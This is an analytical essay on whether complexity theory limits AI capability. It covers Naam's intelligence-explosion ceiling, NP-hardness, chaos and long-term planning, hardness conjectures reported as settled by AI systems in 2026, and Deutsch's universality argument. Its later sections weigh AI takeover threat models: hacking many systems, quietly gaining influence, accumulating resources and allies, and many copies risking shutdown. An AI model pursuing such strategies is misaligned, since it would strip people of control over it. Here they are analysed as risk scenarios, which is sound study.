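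Chess adds an opponent. An ordinary board has a finite number of positions, so theorists study chess on an n × n board, with more pieces as the board grows. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that determining whether a player can force a win is EXPTIME-complete if no rule ends long games in a draw. EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in some power of n. *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* notes that EXPTIME is known to be larger than P, whereas nobody has proved this for NP or PSPACE. This generalized chess problem therefore provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, yet computers still came to beat every human player on the ordinary board.

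### Naam's argument against a sudden explosion

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, published in early 2014, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam uses ideas from complexity theory to argue against a sudden intelligence explosion. He accepts that people could build digital minds and that this would be very important, but denies that such a mind could make itself godlike almost instantly, because most interesting problems get disproportionately harder as they grow. For example, chemists can't simulate molecules exactly beyond a few electrons, and even their fastest approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the molecule's size. Naam supposes that designing intelligence might be similar.

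In the original version, he wrote that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. If designing a mind of ability I takes I² units of work, and an AI of ability 2 can do two units, it can design a mind of ability √2 (1.41), about 70% of 2. But this can't be right, because the team, with an ability of 1, designed an AI with an ability of 2, and a better designer shouldn't do worse. The AI could also copy itself, as *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out.

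Naam corrected the figure in an updated version. If a team of ability 1 can design an AI of ability 2, and the difficulty of designing an AI grows as the square of its ability, then an AI of ability A can design one of ability 2√A. The first AI's successors have abilities of 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67. The gains shrink from 41% to 19% to 9%, and ability never exceeds 4, twice that of the first AI.

This ceiling depends heavily on the exponent. If difficulty grows as Iᵏ, with k greater than 1, the ceiling is 2 to the power k/(k − 1):

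| Exponent k | First AI | Second AI | Third AI | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.17 | 4.32 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 2,048 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | None |

Naam is right that any exponent above 1 produces a ceiling in this model, but a ceiling of 2,048 times the whole team's ability would not be reassuring. Even a ceiling of 4 times would leave the AI much more capable than the team. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares this to a runaway train, which is dangerous because its operators have lost control of it, even though it doesn't accelerate forever.

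An ability of 4 also has no clear meaning outside AI research, because Paul Baumbart, the reader who drew Naam's graphs, defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research and development. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an example of how a scale can mislead. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard rating, but because Elo is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

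The model also gives every generation the same resources. If computing power instead doubles with each generation, and the amount of design work doubles with it, there is no ceiling even when k is 2, and ability eventually doubles with each generation as well. Naam acknowledged that the graphs left out hardware improvements from elsewhere.

Economists have tried to measure some of these quantities. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) derives two conditions for an explosion. AI labour must be a good enough substitute for computing power in research, and self-improvement must outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The paper's baseline estimate satisfies the first condition. For the second, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates on both sides of the threshold above which progress would feed on itself, but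 the underlying data have serious problems. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations. The comparison still seems fair, since both involve multiplying quantities that nobody knows precisely.

Naam's conclusion about speed has better support than his conclusion about the ceiling, but the support doesn't come from complexity theory. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that ability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time needed for each generation shrinks rapidly towards zero, a condition it considers highly unlikely. If ability doubled with every generation and each generation took six months, a thousandfold increase would take about five years. That is far from instantaneous, but still very fast for governments trying to respond.

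Naam also points to Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores worked on designing better processors, yet the time chips took to double in performance stayed roughly constant. This is weak evidence about AI, because the engineers didn't think any faster when the chips improved. Naam is more persuasive in saying that the first AI to surpass a single person would be far less capable than all the people and machines that had built it. That gap might not last long, though, since the AI's owners could run many copies.

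### From hard problems to small consequences

*Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out the steps that someone would need to get from complexity theory to the conclusion that AI will have only small effects:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or of similar difficulty.
2. Such tasks can only be solved when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
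4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

This conclusion is stronger than Naam's, since he expected digital minds to matter a great deal. The essay argues that each of these premises is questionable or false.

NP-hardness usually concerns exact solutions in the worst case, but an agent often needs only a good approximate solution to the case it faces, such as the nearly optimal tour of 1.9 million cities. It can also repeat a randomised method until the chance of error is negligible, or change the problem. A warehouse robot, for example, doesn't need to see as well as a person if someone puts barcodes on the floor. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the shapes of many proteins by learning from known structures, although Naam cites protein folding as a problem that can be exponentially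 hard. Nobody has proved his other claim, that finding the shortest tour takes exponential time.

The benefit of extra computing power depends on the planning method. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, an agent that can solve problems of size 60 would reach only size 70 with a thousand times more computing power, as the impossibility argument requires. If the method takes n² steps, the same increase would take the agent from size 60 to about 1,900. Complexity classes also ignore constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality, so two agents subject to the same bound may differ enormously in what they can do. A capable agent could also acquire more hardware.

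The essay quotes Scott Aaronson's reply to the idea that P ≠ NP would protect us from robots. Aaronson argues that machines could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, as long as their imperfect heuristics were better than the imperfect ones evolution gave us. He adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one. Both points seem right, because the outcome of a conflict depends on how the two sides compare, and the theorems limit both.

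Small advantages can also bring large rewards in competition. In 2016 the best chess program, Komodo, had an Elo rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2882. Under the Elo formula, Komodo's expected score against Carlsen would be 94% in each game. If no games were drawn, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. But some contests don't reward extra skill. A sensible ten-year-old can draw with a perfect player at noughts and crosses, and practice doesn't improve anyone's odds at roulette.

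Small advantages can also grow over time. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% ends up with 59% more money after 50 years. The number of capable agents matters too. Training a champion Go player takes at least 15 years and a search among millions of children, while anyone with the hardware can copy a Go program in minutes.

These replies defeat the argument from complexity, but they don't show that AI will be powerful. The argument's conclusion could still be true for another reason, such as the world being more like roulette than chess.

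### Chaos and long-term strategy

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue for a limit on planning that doesn't depend on worst cases. They expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science, but doubt it will have much advantage in long-term strategy, such as running a company for a decade or taking over the world. They argue that the world is so noisy that, far enough into the future, the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb.

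A simple example shows how chaos limits prediction. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop any whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. Repeat this many times. Each step doubles any error in the starting number, so an error of one in a million makes the forecast useless after about 20 steps. Someone who knows the number a thousand times more precisely can forecast only about ten steps further. In general, if an error of size δ grows at a rate λ, it reaches an intolerable size Δ after a time

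T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, each extra step of foresight requires multiplying measurement precision. Barak and Edelman claim that economies and societies are similarly sensitive to small differences, but not that they are chaotic in this strict sense. They note that heavy computation helps weather forecasters most over days to weeks, and that much longer forecasts regress towards the average.

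Barak and Edelman also cite the Swedish army's entrance tests, in which men who became doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average. The chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above average, though they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information well were the key to strategy, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

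But in the same data, executives' scores rise with company size, from about 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group to 0.6 and then 0.85. This suggests that ability helps people run larger organisations, or at least get to the top of them. Barak and Edelman respond in a footnote that companies paying such high salaries would presumably hire cleverer executives if doing so made them better off. That may be true of the people available, but it is weak evidence about an AI that differs from all of them by much more than they differ from one another.

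Another argument is that long tasks are hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task. If each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 38,000 survives 100 actions, so the AI rarely learns anything from a long task. Game-playing programs get around this by replaying positions millions of times, but nobody can replay a decade of running a business. Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding progress along the way, where they can recognise it.

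Barak and Edelman's most useful point is that an AI with long-term goals would face people who had AI engineers, advisers and security tools of their own. They imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI staff, and see little reason to think the first would win easily. To take over, an AI would therefore need long-term planning to give it a decisive advantage, not just a possible one.

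One reader replied under the essay that an AI needs to find only one kind of elaborate strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. The logic is correct, though the strategy would also have to lead to power. Another reader objected to Barak and Edelman treating science as short-term work on the grounds that others can judge each paper on its merits. Richard Hamilton outlined a possible proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned the outline into a proof. If good scientists need long-term plans, an AI that surpasses them will probably be good at long-term planning too, at least in science.

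Another weakness is that chaos limits prediction more than control. In the doubling example, someone who sees the number at every step and can nudge it slightly can keep it close to a chosen path indefinitely. Similarly, a planner that revises its plans every day mostly needs good forecasts for the next few days, and one that notices and reacts faster than its rivals has an advantage even if nobody can predict far ahead. Freeman Dyson summarized John von Neumann's hopes for weather forecasting as "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Nobody has learned to control the weather, so this objection applies only where an agent can observe the system closely and influence it strongly enough.

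Some long-term strategies don't need precise predictions. An agent can accumulate money, computing power and allies without knowing what will happen, because they are useful in almost any future. Barak and Edelman could answer that this strategy is simple enough for people to follow too. The outcome between people and AI would then depend on who carries it out better, and carrying it out is mostly short-term work, at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel.

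Direct evidence would have to come from AI systems that pursue a strategy for years. *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay, observed that AI systems were nowhere near able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. It also pointed out that groups of humans do this without help from any higher intelligence, so nothing in principle prevents a machine from doing it. Models have since become much better at long software tasks, but programmers can usually test software as soon as it's written, so this progress is in the kind of work where Barak and Edelman predicted success. It doesn't settle whether AI will be much better than people at strategy over several years.

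### Which dangers need perfect plans

These results show that no planner can quickly find the best plan for every problem, unless some widely believed conjectures are false. No forecaster, however intelligent, can predict chaotic systems in detail far in advance, because those systems magnify small errors. An AI that foresees every human response years in advance and follows a plan guaranteed to succeed is unrealistic.

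Most serious accounts of AI risk don't require such an AI. An AI that tries to break into thousands of computer systems needs only some attempts to succeed. An AI that slowly gains influence can change its plans when something goes wrong, as human conspirators do. People could also lose control without any AI having a long-term plan, if they hand over one decision after another because the machine does each job better.

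Defenders face the same limits. Governments cannot compute the best AI policy or predict in detail what a law will do over twenty years, so they too have to rely on imperfect heuristics.

Unpredictability could help people, because an AI that can't be sure of success risks discovery and shutdown if it acts. That risk might deter a single cautious system with a lot to lose, but it would help less against a reckless one, or against thousands of copies that can each make an attempt.

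## Hardness results that rest on unproved assumptions

Many of the bounds on planning assume that P and NP differ, and other hardness results rest on stronger assumptions. In October 2026, AI systems proved one of these stronger assumptions and refuted several others. The refutations give people who use hardness results in arguments about AI examples of what happens to a result when its assumption fails.

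### Hardness without assumptions

A few problems have been proved hard without relying on unproved assumptions. The time hierarchy theorem establishes this with the same trick as the halting proof. The proof uses a program D that reads the text of any program, runs that program on its own text for at most 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text, and then gives the opposite answer. If the program hasn't answered by then, D answers yes. D needs somewhat more than 2ⁿ steps.

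Suppose a polynomial-time program always gave the same answers as D. With enough blank lines added to its text, it would finish within the time limit when run on that text, so D would obtain its answer and return the opposite one. This is a contradiction, so no polynomial-time program can solve the problem D solves. That problem is in EXPTIME, and every problem in EXPTIME reduces to generalized chess. A polynomial-time method for generalized chess would therefore solve D's problem in polynomial time too, so no such method can exist.

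Few problems of practical interest have been proved hard without unproved assumptions. Lance Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the field relies on assumptions because it lacks the tools to prove strong bounds without them. To show that a problem is hard, a researcher has to rule out infinitely many algorithms, as Fortnow observed in a 2018 post on the same blog, whereas one algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easy.

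### Assuming more than P ≠ NP

3-SAT is the standard example of a hard problem in NP. The input is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", each with three variables or their negations, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments. The best algorithm known in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 100 variables, that is about 400 billion steps, compared with about a million trillion trillion assignments.

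If P ≠ NP, 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the stronger assumption that for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Under ETH, researchers might reduce the running time from 1.307ⁿ to 1.2ⁿ or 1.1ⁿ, but they could not bring the base arbitrarily close to 1. Under the strong version, SETH, the best possible running time approaches 2ⁿ as the clauses get longer, so no algorithm can do much better than trying every assignment.

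Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, called this sort of hypothesis reasonable because, after more than 50 years of work, the best algorithms for 3-SAT and similar problems "barely improve on brute force". But most of the evidence was this long failure to find better algorithms. Gasarch had noticed the weakness in a note written about two years before the refutation and published afterwards in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. That seems too good to be true, which is a reason to believe P ≠ NP, but no comparable theorem supported ETH.

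### The refutation

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves 3-SAT, and the same problem with clauses of any fixed length, in

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the running time eventually falls below 1.1ⁿ, then below 1.01ⁿ, and below any other floor someone might propose. This refutes ETH. SETH implies ETH, so it fails as well, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

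Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI's and Anthropic's proofs both have Lean versions. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien checked the statement proved in OpenAI's Lean version and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker running time that still refutes ETH.

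Two other assumptions turned out to be false in the same month. In 3SUM, the task is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and a simple method takes about n² steps. In all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the task is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps with a simple method. Anthropic lowered these exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, though researchers had widely believed that neither could be lowered.

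| Assumption | Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | No polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT | Open |
| ETH | 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some c > 0 | False |
| SETH | With longer clauses, the time approaches 2ⁿ | False |
| 3SUM conjecture | No exponent below 2 | False |
| APSP conjecture | No exponent below 3 | False |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Some approximations are NP-hard | True |

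### Which results lost their support

Researchers have used ETH and SETH to derive many other bounds. IAS's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* lists implications for cryptography, for data structures and for whether basic polynomial-time algorithms can get faster. One bound concerns cliques, which are groups of people in a network who are all friends with one another. If ETH is true, finding the largest clique among n people takes exponential time, and for a clique of fixed size k, no algorithm could do much better than checking every group of k people.

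Another result concerned edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Biologists use it to compare DNA. The textbook method takes about n² steps for strings of length n, and in 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that no algorithm can achieve a lower exponent unless SETH is false. Some journalists reported this as a proof that nobody could improve the method. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi complained about such coverage, and Fortnow replied that overselling was better than no coverage at all. He also wrote that nobody could be completely sure of SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. SETH lasted ten more years, and Vardi's objection now looks sounder than Fortnow's reply.

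Backurs and Indyk's theorem is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to think that edit distance is hard. That doesn't mean edit distance is easy, because their reduction turns a fast method for edit distance into a fast method for SAT, but not the reverse. Fortnow likewise says of all these results that the failure of ETH and SETH doesn't make their implications false.

The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow notes that it doesn't improve on existing ways of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds more variables than the speedup can offset. One natural translation uses one variable for each pairing of a city with a position in the route, so 20 cities need 400 variables.

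### A million variables

An algorithm with a subexponential running time can still be too slow to use. Consider a hypothetical algorithm that takes 2^(n/log n) steps, a simpler and faster running time than the published algorithm's. For a formula with n = 1,000,000 variables, the base-2 logarithm of n is about 20, so the algorithm would take about 2^50,000 steps. That is far fewer than 2^1,000,000, but both are impractical because no computer will ever complete even 2^200 steps.

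If the unspecified constant in the new algorithm's published bound is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the bound comes to about 2^967,000 steps for a million variables, compared with about 2^386,000 for the old record of 1.307ⁿ. On these assumptions, the new bound is lower than the old one only for formulas with more than 10¹⁶⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

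The true threshold is higher still. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm simply tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

Practical SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for a variable, works out what follows, and after each contradiction adds a clause that stops it from repeating the mistake. This can take exponential time on some formulas, but it solves many that have millions of clauses. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning.

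Researchers can learn where to look from an impractical algorithm, but they still have to find a practical one. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, a common kind of optimization problem, but it was too slow to compete with existing methods. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar found another polynomial-time algorithm that was fast in practice.

The gains for 3SUM and APSP are small for a different reason. Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1% of the steps on a list of a million numbers. Gasarch suggests replacing the disproved conjectures with weaker ones, such as that the exponent for 3SUM is at least 1.5, "at least until AI gives" an algorithm that beats that too.

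### An assumption that turned out to be true

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns a colouring puzzle. Each point gets one of a fixed number of colours, and each rule links two points so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. An algorithm can quickly check whether some colouring satisfies every rule by trying each colour for one point and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that for puzzles with no perfect colouring, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish those where some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from those where none satisfies more than 1%, and likewise for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

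This artificial puzzle matters because of what researchers derived from it. The Max Cut problem is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method known since the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. Researchers showed that if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any more than that is NP-hard.

OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a Lean version. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the result makes a range of optimization problems NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard technique does. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that OpenAI also had proofs for Max Cut and related problems that don't use the conjecture.

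These results used to depend on both the Unique Games Conjecture and P ≠ NP, but since 6 October they have depended only on P ≠ NP. This change did not make existing software for dividing networks any worse. The 87.8% limit applies to the worst case, and the same software does better on many networks.

### Whether P ≠ NP will be next

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. In late November, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved a related conjecture about the permanent of a matrix, VP ≠ VNP, without unproved assumptions. For a matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices too, the permanent is the formula for the determinant with every minus sign turned into a plus. Determinants are easy to compute, but according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved that computing permanents by addition and multiplication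 takes more than any polynomial number of operations, at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)). The Ω hides a constant, like the O in the running time for 3-SAT.

Proofs without assumptions can also be weak at practical sizes. If its hidden constant is 1, one such proof shows only that computing the permanent of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes at least about 3 million operations, while the best known method takes roughly 2^1,000.

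Researchers had seen VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). A day later, OpenAI proved a limit on how fast anyone can multiply matrices, which Aaronson had not expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote of feeling "in my bones" for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

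Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) he stood by an old prediction that he won't see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he sees no good way to do that. He compares using language models on the problem to cavemen working together to reach the moon. A reader replied that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematics in months, and that the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres also once looked hopeless because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement.

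Experts have been bad at predicting when open problems will be solved. In January 2026 Gasarch still expected the Unique Games Conjecture to take another 10 to 20 years, as he admits in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). But the AI behind OpenAI's October release solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, as Fortnow points out in *Open No More* (2026), so a run of famous successes doesn't mean that every open problem will soon be solved.

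When P versus NP is settled matters much less for arguments about AI risk than it does to mathematicians. Most of those arguments already assume that P ≠ NP, and a proof would confirm it. A proof that P = NP would be a shock, but Fortnow notes that the algorithm for solving NP problems might be too slow to use.

### How much to discount a conditional theorem

*predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) mentions that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams once gave P ≠ NP a probability of only 80%. That is low for an expert, and Fortnow thought it should be close to 100%. Suppose Williams was right, and a risk argument needs both P ≠ NP and a bridge premise that has a 10% chance of being true. If the two are independent, the argument has an 8% chance of working. Certainty about P ≠ NP would raise this only to 10%, while a bridge premise with a 50% chance of being true would raise it to 40%. The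 conclusion might still be true for other reasons. The Ingenia theorem likewise combines a plausible conjecture with an implausible bridge premise.

An argument that needs something stronger than P ≠ NP deserves less weight than one that needs only P ≠ NP. Gasarch counted four favourite hardness assumptions, of which three had failed and one had held. This doesn't justify giving the next one a 25% chance of holding, because four conjectures that AI happened to settle within a month are not a fair sample of all conjectures. Still, the record shows that decades of failed attempts to refute a conjecture are weaker evidence for it than most experts thought, especially when the searchers were all human.

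Cryptography is the main exception to the rule that disproving a hardness assumption changes little in practice. Designers of an encryption system fix the key size to defeat known attacks with some margin, so a better attack at that size does damage immediately. Aaronson expects that some algorithms found by AI will break systems now in use. This matters for AI risk because a company that uses encryption to stop thieves from copying a dangerous model is relying on an unproved hardness assumption against an adversary. Its security team should ask how long the best known attack takes on the keys it uses, which nobody could work out from ETH even when everyone believed it.

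## What universal computation does and does not imply about minds

Universality results show how much a single machine can do, unlike hardness results, which limit what any machine can do. Turing proved that one universal machine can run any program. Some people infer from this that machines will soon be far more intelligent than we are, but David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, infers that no mind can be fundamentally superior to ours.

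### Programs, networks and an ideal agent

If a program for general intelligence exists, a universal machine can run it, but Turing's theorem doesn't supply the program. With enough memory and time, the computers of the 1950s could have run today's best chess program, but nobody knew how to write it.

The theorem doesn't show that a program for general intelligence exists, either. The Church–Turing thesis, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, which means roughly anything a person could work out by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. A brain might do something else. Searle (2002) describes a tempting thought based on the thesis, that the brain may be a universal Turing machine because such a machine can implement any algorithm. The philosopher Jack Copeland, quoted in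 Pigliucci (2013), calls it a myth that Turing proved a universal machine can simulate any machine at all. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, agrees that the thesis doesn't support the view that minds compute, which is an empirical hypothesis.

The inference from universal computation to minds needs a claim about physics, such as Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. A commenter under Elwes's *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis* (2012) gives the proposal some support, having shown that the quantum equation for charged point particles is computable, but adds that nobody is close to simulating a brain in this detail. Describing the quantum state of even 300 particles with two states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, far too many for any computer to store. In practice, engineers would need a much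 coarser approximation, and the commenter's result doesn't show that such an approximation would think.

The universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in 1989, concerns simple neural networks. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through an S-shaped function σ. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded range of inputs, and any permitted error ε above zero, there are some number of neurons and some weights wᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ for which

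|f(x) − Σ cᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)| < ε

at every input x in the range. The idea is that a neuron with a very large weight acts almost like a step, close to 0 on one side of a threshold and close to 1 on the other. About 50 such steps make a staircase that follows the curve x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.01.

The number of neurons required can be impractically large. A small image has about 1,000 pixels, and dividing the range of each into ten parts gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ cells to cover. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the right weights. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that, even for a network of three neurons, it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights fit a given set of examples. Researchers learned from experiments that training usually works well anyway. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function, but his proof gave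 no reason to expect polynomials to learn to talk.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff induction with planning. It considers every program q that could have produced everything it has seen so far, and treats each as a possible world. A way of behaving, π, then has the value

V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) R(π, q)

where ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits and R(π, q) is the total reward that π would earn in that world up to some final date. A world whose program is ten bits longer counts for 1,024 times less. AIXI follows whichever π has the highest value, so no agent can beat it on this weighted average.

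That is a narrow kind of optimality, because the weights depend on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI stick to a fixed routine by giving too much weight to worlds that punish any change. AIXI also cannot be computed, because identifying the programs that fit its experience would require solving the halting problem. Hutter's computable version considers only programs of up to l bits that run for up to t steps, and needs about t × 2ˡ steps for each decision. If l is 1,000, about two lines of text, that is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. A much rougher approximation from 2011 learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man.

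### Deutsch's case against superhuman minds

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's argument has five premises:

1. Brains are universal computers, so only speed and memory limit which programs they can run.
2. Technology can give human thought as much speed and memory as any other thinker has.
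3. The world is explicable, so no part of it makes sense only to a superior kind of mind.
4. People are universal explainers, able to create any explanation that anyone can.
5. There is no kind of thinker above a universal explainer, so an AGI would be another person.

He concludes that there can be no superhuman mind as such, only faster thinking with more memory, and that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal".

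The first premise is well supported, at least for people who have enough paper to write on, and Hassabis relied on something like it when he told LeCun that brains are approximate Turing machines. The second is a forecast about technology. The other three are conjectures. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch* (2022), that the claim that all interesting problems are soluble is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could refute. He defends it by arguing that anyone could declare anything to be beyond us, so anyone who claims something is impossible needs to explain why. That is a good rule, but it also applies to the claim that superhuman minds are impossible, and Deutsch's explanation for that consists largely of conjectures. He is open about this in the passages quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, where he introduces the fifth premise with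 "my guess" and "tentatively assume".

*Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch 2019) gives a shorter version, which argues that all thinking is computation and any universal computer can emulate any other, so human brains can think anything AGIs can, given equal speed and memory. This version equates carrying out a computation with understanding it. Someone who worked through a chess program by hand would eventually make a brilliant move without knowing why it was good. The longer version avoids this mistake by treating explanation as a separate ability, but then Turing's theorem no longer supports its most important premise.

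Even if all five premises are true, universal explainers can differ enormously in what they achieve. Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults couldn't do tasks like finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except in cases of brain damage, they could come to understand it, because what they lack is software, by which he means knowledge and culture. His example was a man who could learn Mandarin but never will, because he'll never want to enough. If Deutsch is right, two universal minds can be as far apart in ability as a quantum physicist and someone who can't find the expiry date on a driving licence, and an AI could be that far ahead of the physicist without being a new kind of mind.

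### The ant, the grandmaster and the pencil

The mathematician Olle Häggström objected more bluntly in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). He argued that people have many cognitive shortcomings now, whatever they could eventually achieve, so Deutsch's theory doesn't rule out robots that exterminate us. A difference in military power would surely be an important inequality between humans and AIs. In the comments under *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (Häggström, 2022), he added that if universality protected humanity from an army of robots, it would also protect him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen.

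As a commenter pointed out, Deutsch never claimed that robots couldn't wipe us out, and in 2019 he wrote that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". Häggström's objection still defeats any argument that uses universality as a reason not to worry.

The example of an ant with notebooks in *Complexity no Bar to AI* raises two further problems. Any understanding the ant gained would be in the notebooks, not in the ant, and someone would have had to set the ant up to use them well.

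Deutsch's best reply is that people have used notebooks successfully for thousands of years. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Nobody can hold a long proof in their head, but mathematicians can understand one by writing it down and checking it line by line. Human memory is finite, but we can make more paper as we need it. Others can continue our work after we die, so a lifespan doesn't limit what a civilisation can learn. People understand far more with these tools than without them, and the ant has no comparable record.

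### An hour against a thousand years

Suppose an AI can do a task in an hour that would take a person a thousand years. Both can do it in principle, and the ratio between them is about 8.8 million. Now give the person a computer that does part of the work instantly:

| Share of the work the computer does | Time left for the person |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 years |
| 90% | 100 years |
| 99% | 10 years |
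| 99.99% | About five weeks |
| 99.99999% | About 53 minutes |

To keep up, the person has to hand over all but about one ten-millionth of the work. This is realistic for arithmetic, where computers already do a far larger share. Deutsch expects people to delegate this "perspiration" to machines that don't think. But if 1% of the task requires new ideas, the task still takes ten years. In Deutsch's view, only a person or an AGI can have such ideas, and an AGI is someone with its own aims rather than a tool. The remaining option is to speed up human thought itself, and nobody has a device that makes a brain run millions of times faster.

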